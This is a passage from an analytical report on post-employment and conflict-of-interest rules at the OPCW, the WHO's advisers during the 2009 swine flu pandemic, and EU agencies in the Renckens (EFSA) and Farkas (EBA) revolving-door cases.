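In November 2023, the OPCW's member states therefore approved only extensions. The Director-General can extend a person's service by one year at a time, up to three years beyond the normal seven, in no more than ten posts at once. The work must need continuity, and the employee must meet the highest standards of conduct, performance and knowledge sharing. The IAEA's conditions are similar, but it was approving 40 to 50 long-term appointments a year in 2011.

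New Zealand and Mexico brought the rehiring proposal back in November 2024, and the OPCW's Executive Council, a smaller body of member states, adopted it in March 2025. The decision allows the Director-General to open certain posts to former staff, who compete with the other candidates. Former staff should normally have been away for at least three years, but the Director-General can waive this when the work requires it. A rehired staff member gets a second term of seven years, which cannot be extended, and cannot serve a third. Rehired staff can hold at most 20 posts at any one time.

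A person can now work at the OPCW for fourteen years in total, with a gap in the middle. The decision does not expressly exclude people who first received three extra years, so seventeen years may be possible.

The small quotas limit the damage these exceptions could do to independence. But because the Director-General can now grant a few people more time, an inspector nearing the seven-year limit may have a reason not to cause trouble, as at the IAEA. States did ask for annual reports explaining why each extension was necessary, which is more than the IAEA's reviewers found in 2012, when they had to ask for documented decisions.

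### The reviews due in 2026 and 2027

States scheduled a review of each change. The Council was to evaluate the 2023 extensions after a three-year period ending on 30 November 2026 and recommend whether to continue, alter or drop them. The rule on rehiring inspectors was due for review at the 2026 session of the Conference of the States Parties, where all members meet. The Council will review the wider rehiring rule in 2027.

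The 25 most recent entries in Sussex Harvard Information Bank's *OPCW institutional documents*, which ran to 2 November 2026 when consulted, include no decision on tenure. This does not rule one out, because the catalogue has the first and third decisions from the Council's October session but not the second, and it ends before late November, when the Conference met in each of the previous four years.

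Tenure did not seem to be a contentious subject a year earlier. When the Conference considered the Director-General's report on the tenure policy in November 2025, its record listed no statements by delegations on that item. Bangladesh and India both spoke on the next item, about which regions the staff come from. If states do tighten the exceptions, it is more likely to be because of how posts are distributed than because they worry about capture.

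### After the seven years

The OPCW limits how long its staff can serve but has few rules about where they go afterwards. Its staff regulations contain no cooling-off period and do not bar former inspectors from any employer, so an inspector can leave and immediately join a company whose plant he or she inspected that year.

The rules on secrecy are much stricter. Like their IAEA counterparts, former staff may not pass on unpublished information or profit from it. They need written approval to publish anything based on it, and each employee signs a secrecy agreement. The duty of secrecy has no end date, but it is hard to enforce because the heaviest penalty in the staff regulations is dismissal, which does not affect someone who has already left.

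The OPCW's 2017 staff rules require serving staff to get approval for any regular outside job. Staff must also disclose a financial interest in any business they deal with officially, but shares count only if they amount to substantial control. An inspector with a large part of his or her savings in a chemical company's shares, but without substantial control, would not have to disclose them under this rule after visiting the company's plant.

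Like the IAEA's limit, the OPCW's limit weakens old ties but makes the next job matter more. The next job probably matters even more to OPCW inspectors, because very few of them can hope to stay longer and the rules do not make outside offers less valuable.

Recruitment raises the same issue. States have asked the OPCW to train potential inspectors, including people from countries with little or no declarable chemical industry. This suggests that applicants from countries with a large industry have an advantage, presumably because they learned the work in that industry.

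Under the 2025 decision, a former inspector may spend three years at a chemical company or in a defence ministry and then return to The Hague for seven more. States set conditions on the length of the break, the number of posts and the balance of regions, but not on the work inspectors do during the break. The decision also does not require returning inspectors to recuse themselves from inspections involving the employer they have just left.

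## The WHO's advisers in the 2009 swine flu pandemic

The scientists who advised the World Health Organization (WHO), the UN's health agency, on pandemic influenza mostly kept their jobs at universities and government laboratories, unlike OPCW inspectors, who leave one employer before they join the next. Several of the advisers also took fees or research money from companies that made flu drugs and vaccines. In June 2009 WHO declared a pandemic of swine flu, a new H1N1 strain of influenza. The declaration activated governments' contracts to buy vaccine. When the disease turned out milder than many experts had feared, critics suspected that the companies had used the advisers to get the pandemic declared.

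Nobody has produced evidence that industry ties influenced the advice WHO's advisers gave during the 2009 swine flu pandemic. A committee that reviewed the pandemic response for WHO found none in 2011, though it also concluded that WHO had handled its advisers' conflicts of interest poorly.

Staff who changed jobs played little part. The best known of them is Klaus Stöhr, who ran WHO's pandemic preparedness until 2007 and then went to Novartis, a vaccine maker, two years before WHO declared the pandemic. Paul Flynn, a British member of parliament, investigated WHO's response for the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 47 countries. His report, *The handling of the H1N1 pandemic* (Flynn, 2010), gives Stöhr's view that WHO had not needed to go to its highest alert level so early, and that it had then missed signs from the southern hemisphere that the disease was mild. The declaration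 helped to sell vaccine, so Stöhr's criticism of it did not favour his new employer.

### Who wrote the earlier guidance

WHO drew up its first plan for an influenza pandemic in 1999, two years after an outbreak of bird flu in Hong Kong. The plan named six authors and said that they had worked with the European Scientific Working Group on Influenza, but it did not say who funded the group. In June 2010, Deborah Cohen of the BMJ, a medical journal, and Philip Carter of the Bureau of Investigative Journalism in London reported that all of its money came from Roche and other makers of influenza drugs. *WHO and the pandemic flu "conspiracies"* (Cohen and Carter, 2010) also reported that two of the six authors had taken part in Roche-sponsored events the year before the plan came out, one of them while working for WHO.

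The journalists' main findings concerned guidance that WHO published in 2004 on using vaccines and antiviral drugs in a pandemic. Representatives of Roche and of the vaccine maker Aventis Pasteur attended the October 2002 meeting in Geneva that led to the guidance. WHO advised countries to consider how they would secure a supply of antivirals, and said that those planning to use the drugs would have to stockpile them. Many governments did, and by 2010 billions of dollars' worth of oseltamivir (Roche's Tamiflu) and zanamivir (GlaxoSmithKline's Relenza) lay unused in warehouses.

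Three outside experts wrote the relevant parts of the 2004 document, and all three had worked with the companies.

| Author | Part of the 2004 guidance | Company ties that Cohen and Carter reported | What the author had disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fred Hayden, University of Virginia | Antiviral drugs | Roche paid him for lectures and consulting when he wrote it; GlaxoSmithKline did so until 2002 | Said that experts filled out declarations for the 2002 meeting |
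| Arnold Monto, University of Michigan | Vaccines | Fees and research support from Roche and GlaxoSmithKline, research funding from ViroPharma | Had declared these ties openly between 2000 and 2004 |
| Karl Nicholson, University of Leicester | Pandemic influenza | Travel money and fees from Roche (until 2001, he said) and GlaxoSmithKline; earlier fees from three vaccine makers | Had declared these ties in the BMJ and *The Lancet* in 2003 |

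None of the three seems to have hidden anything from WHO. They said that it required everyone who attended such meetings to declare their interests. But WHO published none of these declarations with the guidance, so a health official in a country without its own flu specialists would have had to search medical journals to learn that the expert who wrote the chapter on antivirals was working for a company that made one. Steven Miles, a bioethicist at the University of Minnesota, told CIDRAP that many of those journals were behind paywalls (*BMJ, European group criticize WHO pandemic actions*, 2010).

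The office of WHO's Director-General, Margaret Chan, refused Cohen and Carter's request for the declarations. Under WHO's 2003 rules, people with a conflict should in some cases stay out of the discussion altogether, but outsiders could not tell how WHO had applied the rules without seeing the declarations. A week after the article appeared, WHO said it had reviewed all the forms at the time and regretted the "oversight" of not publishing a summary, according to CIDRAP's *WHO defends pandemic actions, says rules need tightening* (2010).

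It is harder to tell whether the payments changed the advice. The evidence for the drugs was fairly thin. Pekka Kurki, who helped to assess oseltamivir for the European Union's medicines regulator, told the journalists that its effects were clear but "not very impressive", and that the trials had not demonstrated any effect on serious complications. Hayden was also a main author of a Roche-sponsored study that reported a 60 per cent reduction in hospital admissions, which independent reviewers at the Cochrane Collaboration later could not verify. An expert in that position has to judge evidence that includes his own work, which would be awkward even without lecture fees from Roche.

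But officials who received no such fees also wanted antivirals in reserve. In 1999 an advisory committee of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) voted 13 to 4 against approving zanamivir, but the agency's managers approved it anyway. Michael Elashoff, the FDA statistician on the case, said the managers would "feel better" with something on the market in case of a pandemic. If caution alone could persuade them, it could also have persuaded the experts who wrote WHO's guidance. WHO might not have been able to find three experts in the field without company ties, but if it had, they might well have recommended stockpiles too.

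### The committee and the contracts

The International Health Regulations, a treaty that binds nearly every country, let WHO's Director-General declare an international health emergency after consulting an Emergency Committee of outside experts. Margaret Chan, then Director-General, convened one on 25 April 2009, after Mexico and the United States reported cases of the new virus. The committee had fifteen members and one adviser, and it met nine times before she declared the emergency over in August 2010.

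WHO used a separate six-phase alert scale, in which phase 6 meant a pandemic. Chan announced phase 6 on 11 June 2009. The decision was hers, and the committee had less power than some of its critics supposed. Its chair, the Australian virologist John Mackenzie, later said it "did not exist outside meetings". The committee could not call a meeting and gave its views only when WHO asked. Chan consulted only three of its members before moving from phase 4 to phase 5.

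Phase 6 mattered to the companies because of what Flynn called "sleeping contracts". Several European governments had agreed in advance to buy pandemic vaccine, and these agreements took effect when WHO declared a pandemic. Luc Hessel, a spokesman for European vaccine makers, said governments wanted the contracts to avoid negotiating in the middle of an emergency. The manufacturers also took risks, and Cohen and Carter put the companies' investment in a vaccine at about $4 billion. *WHO reveals H1N1 committee's links with big pharma* (Sukkar, 2010) cited a JP Morgan estimate that the industry made $7 billion to $10 billion in profit from vaccines in 2009.

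A technical judgment about how far a virus had spread was therefore worth billions of dollars to a handful of firms. Barbara Mintzes, a drug policy researcher at the University of British Columbia, thought such a trigger invited exploitation. WHO did not write the contracts, and governments could have tied their orders to their own health ministries' decisions. Firms would still have had reason to lobby, but their incentive would have been spread across dozens of governments.

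The best-documented outside pressure on the phase 6 decision came from governments that wanted WHO to wait. Mackenzie recalled that at WHO's annual assembly in May 2009, several countries made "quite an impassioned plea" against moving to phase 6 until there was good evidence of sustained transmission in more places.

### The Council of Europe inquiry

The political attack on WHO began before the journalists published their investigation. In December 2009 Wolfgang Wodarg, a German epidemiologist and outgoing member of the Council of Europe's parliamentary assembly, introduced a motion titled "Faked pandemics". Flynn led the resulting inquiry, which held two public hearings and visited WHO's headquarters. His committee adopted his report on 4 June 2010, the day after the BMJ published its investigation online.

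Flynn concluded that WHO had vastly overrated the seriousness of the disease, that governments had wasted large sums of money, and that WHO's decision-making had "grave shortcomings" in transparency. He was more careful about the drug companies than the motion's title, writing only of their "possible" influence. He said that, because WHO would not name its advisers, any research on the matter depended entirely on investigative journalism. The assembly endorsed the resolution with 60 of 62 votes, according to IP-Watch's *WHO Flu Misconduct Debate Polarising As Independent Review Advances* (2010). The vote shows how little the parliamentarians trusted WHO by then, but they had no more access to the committee's records than Flynn did.

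The draft resolution asked health authorities to publish every expert's declaration of interests and to keep anyone with a conflict out of sensitive decisions. It also suggested a public fund for independent research and advice, which drug companies might have to pay into.

Chan answered the BMJ in a letter, *WHO Director-General replies to the BMJ* (2010). She wrote that commercial interests had "not for one second" entered her decisions, and that the phases depended on virological and epidemiological criteria that would be hard to bend whatever the motive. She accepted that WHO needed stricter rules for dealing with industry. Her point about the criteria is a good defence of the pandemic declaration, but a weaker answer to the complaint about the 2004 guidance, whose writers had no such criteria to constrain them.

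### Sixteen secret names

WHO normally names its expert advisers after they finish their work, which for most groups is a meeting of about a day. The Emergency Committee's work lasted more than fifteen months, and its members went unnamed for that time. WHO said it had considered publishing the names at the start but decided against it because of the economic damage done by SARS, the respiratory disease that spread to about two dozen countries in 2003. It said the damage suggested that companies or governments might lobby the experts in the next emergency.

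Mackenzie strongly supported keeping the committee members' names secret. He had advised WHO during SARS and remembered pressure from drug companies, makers of diagnostic tests and countries. In 2009 he was the only committee member whose name the public knew, and he testified that nobody from the pharmaceutical industry approached him, according to IP-Watch's *Committee Examines Undue Influence, Coordination In WHO Avian Flu Response* (2010). He offered this as evidence that the system worked, but it could equally mean that a named member had not needed the protection.

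The secrecy also gave rather weak protection against lobbying. WHO picked committee members from a roster of about 160 experts. Cohen and Carter obtained the roster, found about fifteen people on it with expertise in influenza, and confirmed three members of the committee. One was Monto, whose biography at a professional society mentioned his membership. A vaccine company would know this small field better than two journalists did. Secrecy also does nothing about ties that exist before an appointment. A company already paying a member doesn't need to know who is on the committee, and secrecy prevents people who might object to the payments from doing so.

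WHO did publish the names of its standing group of vaccine advisers, with summaries of their interests. In July 2009 this group recommended who should get the swine flu vaccine first. David Salisbury, who chaired it, complained that journalists still subjected its members to unfair personal abuse, and he blamed the secrecy around the other committee. He thought WHO should hide the source of its advice only where disclosure might put people in danger, as with bioterrorism.

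WHO released the names in August 2010, once the pandemic was over. Five members and the adviser had declared interests, which WHO's *H1N1 IHR Emergency Committee* summarises:

- Arnold Monto had consulted for GlaxoSmithKline, Novartis, Roche, Baxter and Sanofi, for less than $10,000 in each case, and his research unit had a grant from Sanofi Pasteur for a vaccine trial.
- Nancy Cox's unit at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention received money from the drug makers' international federation.
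- John Wood's unit at a British government institute did contract research for several vaccine makers.
- Maria Zambon's laboratory at Britain's Health Protection Agency did contract work for five of them.
- Neil Ferguson of Imperial College London, the adviser, had consulted for Roche, Novartis and GlaxoSmithKline until 2007, when he earned less than $7,000 from this work.
- Claude Thibeault had been a medical consultant to the International Air Transport Association, the airlines' trade body, since 2004.

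Four members and the adviser therefore had ties to the drug industry, which explains Sukkar's count of five out of sixteen. WHO had told the rest of the committee about these interests and judged that none justified excluding anyone, even partially.

In three of the five cases the money went to a laboratory and, as far as the declarations show, not to the scientist. Government laboratories test vaccines and prepare reference materials for manufacturers as part of their public duties, and Wood said that his institute had to work closely with industry for this reason. Such funding creates a weaker interest than a personal fee does, but a laboratory head who depends on contract income still has an interest in keeping it. Monto had the most direct interest. Company figures show that GlaxoSmithKline paid him $3,000 in speaker's fees between the second and last quarters of 2009, roughly when the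 committee was advising on the pandemic and the company was making vaccine for it.

The debate focused so heavily on the drug companies that Thibeault's interest got little attention. Yet airlines stood to gain from one of WHO's first recommendations in the emergency, that countries should not close their borders or restrict travel. The regulations call for as little interference with traffic as possible, so the advice can be explained without airline influence. The declaration, from which vaccine makers stood to gain, could likewise be explained without their influence.

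### Whether WHO changed the definition

Wodarg argued that WHO could declare a pandemic only because it had just loosened its criteria for one. Until 4 May 2009, WHO stated on its website that influenza pandemics bring "enormous numbers of deaths and illness". That day it edited the page to say that they can be mild or severe. Flynn regarded this as clear evidence that WHO had dropped severity from its definition. A WHO spokeswoman did not help the organization's case when she said that the old definition had been an error.

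WHO replied that the phrase described what a pandemic of H5N1 bird flu might be like and had never been a definition. H5N1 killed about 60 per cent of people with confirmed infections but rarely spread from person to person. The formal criteria were in WHO's pandemic preparedness plan, and Chan pointed out that WHO had completed the current version in February 2009, after two years of consultation and before anyone knew of the new virus. The plan is dated 25 April 2009, the day of the first Emergency Committee meeting, so the timing understandably looked odd to outsiders.

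WHO has the better case on the narrow point. Chan's declaration was based on the phases in the plan, which depended on how far the virus had spread, so editing a web page could not have made the declaration possible. The 2011 review also accepted that the official definition had always been about spread alone, but it blamed WHO for changing the page without notice and for being slow to admit that its own wording had caused the confusion.

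The dispute exposed a problem with the contracts. A government that tied its order to phase 6 had agreed to buy vaccine for any pandemic, including a mild one. Some governments may not have realised this, because WHO had said on its website that pandemics kill enormous numbers of people.

### What the 2011 review could and could not find

Chan asked for an outside assessment in January 2010, and a committee under Harvey Fineberg, president of the US Institute of Medicine, began work that April. In its report, *Implementation of the International Health Regulations (2005)* (WHO, 2011), the committee found no evidence of "attempted or actual influence by commercial interests" on WHO's advice or decisions. It added that, as far as it could determine, no critic had produced direct evidence either.

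Fineberg's committee had more evidence than the journalists or the Council of Europe. WHO gave it unrestricted access to internal documents, including confidential legal papers that members could read after signing non-disclosure agreements. It also interviewed WHO staff, advisers and company representatives. If a manufacturer had written to Chan's office asking for phase 6, or if staff had complained about pressure from an adviser, the committee would have had a reasonable chance of finding out.

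The review committee's methods were less suited to detecting private conversations or sincere bias. The committee e-mailed the fifteen members of the Emergency Committee about their experience. Eight replied, as did the adviser, and none had noticed pressure from third parties. But all four members with drug-industry ties could have been among the seven who did not answer, and people are poor judges of their own biases. Someone who has spent twenty years on influenza vaccines probably believes in them, which is why companies want that person as a consultant. A reviewer could not detect this kind of bias from the minutes, because the expert's opinion would be honest.

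The reviewers could have compared what members with and without ties advised at each meeting, since WHO had kept records and handed them over. But only five of the sixteen members had ties, so a comparison would have shown only a very large difference. The clearest conflicts also dated from the 2004 guidance, which was outside the committee's task. It was asked to examine the regulations, which came into force in 2007, and the response to the pandemic.

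The timing of the declaration is better evidence than anyone's testimony of whether commercial pressure rushed it. Companies with sleeping contracts would have wanted phase 6 as early as possible, but the WHO review found that WHO waited until the virus was undeniably spreading through communities in several regions. Some of the Emergency Committee members who replied thought it had waited too long, and none thought it had acted too soon. This makes it hard to believe that commercial pressure rushed the decision, but it doesn't answer Flynn's other question of why WHO stayed at the highest alert level for so long after the disease had proved mild.

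The reviewers also thought that WHO's fears had been reasonable at the time. Of 899 patients admitted to Mexican hospitals with the virus by 1 June 2009, 58 became critically ill, and 41 per cent of those died. Governments had to order vaccine within weeks of seeing such figures, while the pandemic's severity remained very uncertain through the middle of the year. Most cases never reached a hospital, so the figures exaggerated the danger to an average patient, but nobody yet knew by how much.

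Critics of WHO made an arguable case that policy had departed from the public interest, which is one part of Carpenter and Moss's test for capture. The test also requires evidence that the industry intended and acted to bring about that departure, and the critics showed only that it had a motive and an opportunity.

### How close the reviewers were to WHO

Before the review reported, critics complained that many of its 29 panellists were trusted WHO advisers or government employees who might whitewash any failures (Medical Xpress, 2010). According to Cohen and Carter, 13 of the 29 were on the same roster of experts from which WHO had chosen the Emergency Committee. One of the 13 was Mackenzie, the Emergency Committee's chair, whose own work the panel was to judge. The final report lists him among four members who "had to resign" during the review, and also among the witnesses.

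Government employees on the review committee had their own interest in its findings. WHO's *IHR Review Committee Members* (2011) lists senior disease-control officials from countries such as Norway, Indonesia and Albania. Governments had bought the vaccine, and officials who had worked on their own country's response might have found it uncomfortable to conclude that WHO had misled everyone.

This probably made the reviewers more sympathetic. They explained WHO's caution by "the core public-health ethos" of preventing disease, which most of them shared, and suggested that critics had overlooked it. But they also criticised WHO for lacking a robust and open procedure for dealing with conflicts of interest, for keeping the names secret, and for failing to acknowledge that some of the criticism was legitimate. The committee let journalists into its hearings and took evidence from some of WHO's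 sharpest critics, including Flynn and Fiona Godlee, the BMJ's editor. Members close to WHO may have interpreted ambiguous evidence generously, but they would have found it harder to bury a damaging document, because any of their 25 or so colleagues could have objected.

A panel with no links to WHO would have been more convincing, but it would have been hard to assemble because people who understand pandemic response have usually worked for a government, WHO or a company.

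### Using experts who have ties

The same shortage of experts affects the debate over whether those with industry ties should advise WHO at all. Michael Osterholm, an infectious disease specialist at the University of Minnesota, told CIDRAP that only a small group of researchers had ever focused on antiviral treatment for flu, and that excluding everyone who had worked with the companies would exclude "the universe of expertise". Nicholson similarly said that companies and people with conflicts hold some of the most relevant information.

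Mintzes accepted that WHO needed to hear from experts with company ties, but wanted a "firewall" between giving evidence and making recommendations. These experts could brief a committee and answer its questions, then leave before it decided. Fineberg tended to agree, telling the BMJ that "revealing is not enough" for someone whose judgment influences policy.

A firewall would have worked quite well for the 2004 guidance. Two years passed between the meeting and publication, and a generalist who knew how to assess clinical trials could have written the chapter on antivirals after interviewing Hayden. A firewall would have been harder to apply to the Emergency Committee, which WHO assembled within 48 hours and which needed people who could interpret incomplete data on a new virus. Wood, Zambon and Cox ran laboratories that did this kind of work. Recusing them would have removed much of the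 committee's knowledge of the virus to guard against a fairly weak conflict. Monto's conflict was stronger, and the committee would have lost less expertise by recusing him from questions about vaccines.

### The rules since 2011

The WHO review recommended that WHO publish the name, background and relevant relationships of each Emergency Committee member when it proposes to appoint them. Because an emergency leaves no time for consultation beforehand, members would start work on probation while the public commented. The review also recommended that WHO appoint an ethics officer and set clear standards for when a conflict of interest disqualifies someone and when WHO may make an exception for expertise it cannot get elsewhere. The committee's discussions would stay confidential so that members could speak freely. The reviewers thought this confidentiality made openness about the appointments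 more important.

The members of the Emergency Committee were divided on whether to publish names. Of the nine who answered the reviewers' e-mail, five favoured it and four, including Mackenzie, opposed it. Some wanted WHO to provide legal support and help with the media if it published the names.

In 2011 WHO's member states passed a resolution urging countries to support all fifteen of the review's recommendations, according to WHO's *Role of the IHR in the H1N1 Outbreak and Response*. WHO has since stopped keeping its advisers' names secret. During the COVID-19 pandemic, for instance, it published the list of Emergency Committee members while they were still meeting. Experts still declare their own interests, and WHO's staff still decide which of those interests matter, so the system depends on experts being honest and on officials being willing to exclude a useful expert.

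Member states also revisited the definition of a pandemic when they amended the International Health Regulations in 2024. The amendments, which have applied to most countries since September 2025, add a higher level of alert called a "pandemic emergency". Besides spreading widely, the disease must exceed the capacity of health systems or be at high risk of doing so, and it must cause or threaten substantial social or economic disruption. The definition is part of a treaty, so the WHO secretariat cannot change it on its own.

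Swine flu might not have met that standard by the end of 2009. In June, when its severity was still very uncertain, a committee could have argued that the risk was high and would have had to rely on influenza specialists for that judgment.

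## EU agency officials who left for the industry

European Union agencies can forbid a departing employee to take a particular job, which the staff regulations of the IAEA and the OPCW do not allow. The agencies seldom use this power. The European Ombudsman's *Decision on how EU agencies deal with ‘revolving door’ cases* (2026) reports that an inspection of 34 notifications of new jobs found only one refusal.

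Much of what is publicly known about how agencies handle this power comes from two earlier cases. Suzy Renckens left the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) for Syngenta in 2008, and EFSA left no record of considering a ban. The European Banking Authority (EBA) considered a ban when Adam Farkas left for a lobby group in 2020, but decided against it. Nobody showed in either case that the new job had affected a decision.

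### What Article 16 allows

Article 16 of the EU Staff Regulations, the employment law of the EU civil service, lets EU institutions restrict the work their former staff take up. It also covers agency staff on temporary contracts and the Commission officials who oversee AI companies. Anyone who intends to start a new occupation, paid or unpaid, within two years of leaving must first tell their former employer. If the work is related to what the person did in their last three years of service and could conflict with the institution's "legitimate interests", the institution may forbid it or attach conditions. If the institution does not reply within 30 working days, it is deemed to have consented.

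An agency also has to respect the right to work in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, so it should forbid a job only when milder conditions would not protect the agency well enough.

Those were the rules when Renckens left. A 2014 reform added that, for twelve months after senior officials leave, the agency must in principle bar them from lobbying its staff on matters they were responsible for in their last three years. The agency must also publish information about these cases every year.

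EU agencies can discipline former officials, which the OPCW can hardly do. Penalties range from a warning to, in certain cases, the loss of pension rights.

### Renckens's move to Syngenta

Renckens ran EFSA's unit for genetically modified organisms (GMOs) until her contract ended on 31 March 2008. She started at Syngenta on 15 May. Four days later she e-mailed former colleagues and members of the GMO panel, the outside scientists who assess such plants for EFSA, to tell them about her new post and that she would be "among those asking about progress on specific files". According to the European Ombudsman's decision on the case (775/2010/ANA), Article 16 required her to give notice before she started. EFSA's own rules also required a form describing both jobs, and her e-mail does not seem to have met that requirement either.

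The e-mail apparently never reached EFSA's human resources department. In December 2009, after the German group Testbiotech began asking questions, EFSA wrote to Renckens that it had no record of her having a new job when she left, and asked her for an update. By then she had met the agency several times in a delegation from EuropaBio, the biotechnology companies' association. EFSA later listed five meetings with her in the two years after she left, including one in March 2010, four months after Testbiotech publicly criticised her move.

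EFSA raised no objection and set no conditions. Testbiotech complained to the Ombudsman on 24 March 2010, a week before the two-year period ended, and asked for an immediate ban on Renckens lobbying EFSA. The period had ended by the time the Ombudsman asked EFSA for its opinion two months later.

Nikiforos Diamandouros, the Ombudsman at the time, examined how EFSA had handled the move. He did not examine the plants Renckens's unit had worked on, so his inquiry could not have found an assessment that was too lenient. Neither he nor EFSA could establish when she and Syngenta began to talk. If they began after 31 March, she had no offer while she ran the unit. EFSA said late in the inquiry that she had told it she had no job lined up when she left, but it gave no evidence for this. It also said it had never seen any sign that she had broken her duty of confidentiality.

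### The defence that support staff do not decide

EFSA's main argument was that Renckens had made no decisions. Her unit gave the GMO panel what EFSA called "secretarial support". Only panel members can approve the agency's scientific opinions on applications, and EFSA staff cannot sit on the panel. The Commission and the member states then decide whether to authorise the plant.

This argument has some force, because the head of the unit could not have secured a favourable opinion for a company without persuading a panel of scientists. Any leniency on her part would therefore have been worth less to the company, which would have had less reason to reward it with a job.

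Testbiotech (2010) replied that a leading staff member can influence a panel in many ways, such as by preparing its decisions, drafting guidelines and meeting companies. This is plausible, since the panel's members have other jobs and probably rely on permanent staff for much of the preparation. But neither side produced evidence of how far the unit had shaped any opinion.

Diamandouros accepted that EFSA might be right that there was no conflict of interest, but he called its approach "unduly narrow". He said EFSA should have compared Renckens's work there with her work at Syngenta. After five years as head of the unit, she could be expected to know how the agency and its panels worked, and her own e-mail suggested that the new job involved close contact with them. Her knowledge and contacts were useful to an employer whether or not she had ever approved an opinion.

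The wording of Article 16 supports him, since it covers jobs related to the official's "work" and does not mention decisions. EFSA's reading would also have exempted nearly all its employees. No employee can sit on a scientific panel, so on that reading none could have a conflict of interest over a panel's opinion.

The European Banking Authority (2020) later made a similar point about its own staff in a letter to the Ombudsman. It wrote that no individual employee has "decisive input" into its regulatory or supervisory work, because a board of national supervisors approves all its core tasks. Yet under the criteria attached to the letter, an employee's influence over decisions is a reason for stricter conditions. The two statements are compatible, because people can influence a decision that they do not control. An official's lack of a formal vote therefore does not show that a move is harmless.

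### How far EFSA met the recommendations

In December 2011 Diamandouros found maladministration, meaning that EFSA had fallen short of its own rules and good administrative practice. He made three draft recommendations, and in May 2013 he assessed how far EFSA had met them.

Diamandouros wanted EFSA to make employees disclose any negotiations with a future employer while still in post, and to state clearly that the talks themselves may be a conflict of interest. In February 2012 EFSA began to require staff to declare negotiations with any employer that had an interest in its work. But it would treat the talks as a possible conflict only if the employee had received an offer and had tasks that affected EFSA's decision-making. Diamandouros thought these conditions too restrictive. Under the condition about tasks, a later head of the GMO unit could also have repeated the old defence that the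 unit only supported the panel. The declaration form had space for past and current interests but not for a future job.

EFSA did not follow the recommendation to admit its failure in the Renckens case. It insisted that it had assessed the move, though not "in a traceable manner", and found no conflict. It explained that Renckens was the first employee to join a company in a relevant sector. Diamandouros saw no record of an assessment. He pointed out that if EFSA had made one in May 2008, it was hard to understand why it had to ask Renckens about her job in December 2009. He considered reporting the agency to the European Parliament, but decided that this would not be useful now that EFSA's rules had improved. Testbiotech (2012) still wanted a detailed analysis of what had gone wrong and who was responsible.

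The remaining recommendation was for EFSA to obtain a proper description of the old and new jobs in future cases, assess the links between them thoroughly and keep a record. EFSA followed it in full. When another employee left for a relevant industry in 2011, EFSA's lawyers compared his tasks with those of the new post. EFSA allowed the move but barred him for a year from approaching former colleagues and EFSA's experts to get non-public documents or information.

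EFSA has refused to admit fault, but it has changed its practice. In 2026 the European Ombudsman cited its step-by-step procedure for assessing new jobs as good practice for other agencies. EFSA now also searches online for the names of former senior staff and sends them reminders every six months for two years. If it had made such checks in 2008, it would probably have noticed Renckens's job without a campaign group pointing it out.

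### Farkas and the bank lobby

In August 2019 Adam Farkas, executive director of the European Banking Authority (EBA) since 2011, asked permission to become chief executive of the Association for Financial Markets in Europe (AFME), which represents mainly large multinational banks and lobbies the EBA. The EBA helps write and harmonise the rules for Europe's banks. It also coordinates stress tests, which check whether large banks could survive a severe shock and, according to Reuters, give the agency commercially sensitive information.

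The EBA agreed that the potential conflict of interest was "very significant". It considered a ban but concluded that conditions would be enough, and its board approved the move in September 2019 on these terms:

- For the rest of his time at the EBA, Farkas would do only administrative work, without access to privileged information, and he would spend the last three months on paid leave.
- For two years after joining AFME, he could not lobby EBA staff or contact them professionally.
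- For 18 months after leaving, he could not help AFME or its members on topics directly linked to his last three years of work, such as stress tests and bank capital standards.
- He could never disclose or exploit confidential information from his time at the EBA.

These terms went well beyond the standard twelve-month lobbying ban, but the Commission had argued for a stricter approach when the board was considering the draft. In January 2020 the European Parliament called on the EBA to review its decision and suggested that Parliament's own members avoid contact with Farkas for two years.

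Emily O'Reilly, Diamandouros's successor as European Ombudsman, concluded in May 2020 that the EBA should have forbidden the move, and that if this move did not justify a ban, no move would. She reasoned that Farkas could not forget what he knew, and that this knowledge would influence his choices at AFME even if he never repeated it. Nobody could check whether he was advising AFME's staff on how to lobby, and his contacts were so good that he could probably still use them after the restrictions expired. She also found that the approval had harmed public trust in the EBA, which was set up after the financial crisis to improve bank supervision.

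Some of these arguments also count against the remedy O'Reilly proposed, a temporary ban of, for example, two years. Farkas would have remembered a good deal after two years, and most of his contacts would still have been in their posts. Her point about monitoring is stronger, because a ban is easy to check when everyone can see who runs AFME, whereas outsiders cannot tell what its chief executive says to his staff about capital rules.

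The European Banking Authority (EBA) had given weight to Farkas's right to work. Change Finance, the coalition of civil society groups that brought the complaint, answered that a ban would have kept him out of one job and left him free to take others. This argument seems right for a senior official with many options. It would be less convincing for a junior specialist, especially as the EBA cannot pay people while it keeps them out of a job. The European Central Bank can, but the EBA says the Staff Regulations do not allow it to do the same.

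### The months before he resigned

A recruitment firm working for AFME first contacted Farkas on 18 April 2019. AFME interviewed him between May and July and offered him the job on 29 July, and he told the EBA's chair on 1 August. During those three and a half months he kept all his duties, including work on how the EU should apply Basel III, the international standards for bank capital. In July he agreed to circulate AFME position papers inside the EBA, although the EBA said no further e-mails followed.

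If the hope of a job ever influenced his work, it would have been in this period. The EBA argued that his tasks at the time created no risk of a conflict of interest. O'Reilly thought that hoping for a post at AFME at least partly aligns an employee's interests with AFME's, but she did not identify any work he had tilted in its favour.

On this part of the case, she found maladministration only in what the EBA did after he gave notice. The EBA did not cut off his access to confidential information until 23 September, more than seven weeks later. It replied that its staff had stopped sending him such information when he returned from leave in late August, but accepted that he may still have had access to some of it on its systems.

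Disclosing job talks is the obvious remedy, but employees have good reason to avoid it, because the talks may fail and leave them with a suspicious manager. Some agencies now encourage staff to go early to an ethics team, which can advise whether the manager needs to know. That is probably more realistic, but it still depends on employees coming forward.

### What the EBA changed

O'Reilly's ruling came three months after Farkas had started at AFME, too late for the EBA to withdraw its permission. The EBA accepted her recommendations for the future. Later that month it barred him from a second post, as a non-executive director of TheCityUK, which represents British financial firms. The EBA wrote in its letter that the ban would last until 1 February 2021, "two years" after he left, but that date was only one year after his departure.

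The European Ombudsman's *Decision in case 2168/2019/KR* records that the EBA also made it the rule to suspend a person's access to confidential information once they announce a move, unless the new job is in the public sector or unrelated to their work. Its vacancy notices now summarise the restrictions on later jobs, and it has published guidance on how long it may bar senior people from different kinds of job.

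| Post at the EBA | Bank or significant investment firm | Other financial institution | Organisation that lobbies the EBA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chair or executive director | 12–24 months | 6–12 months | 12–24 months |
| Director or adviser | 6–12 months | 3–6 months | 6–12 months |

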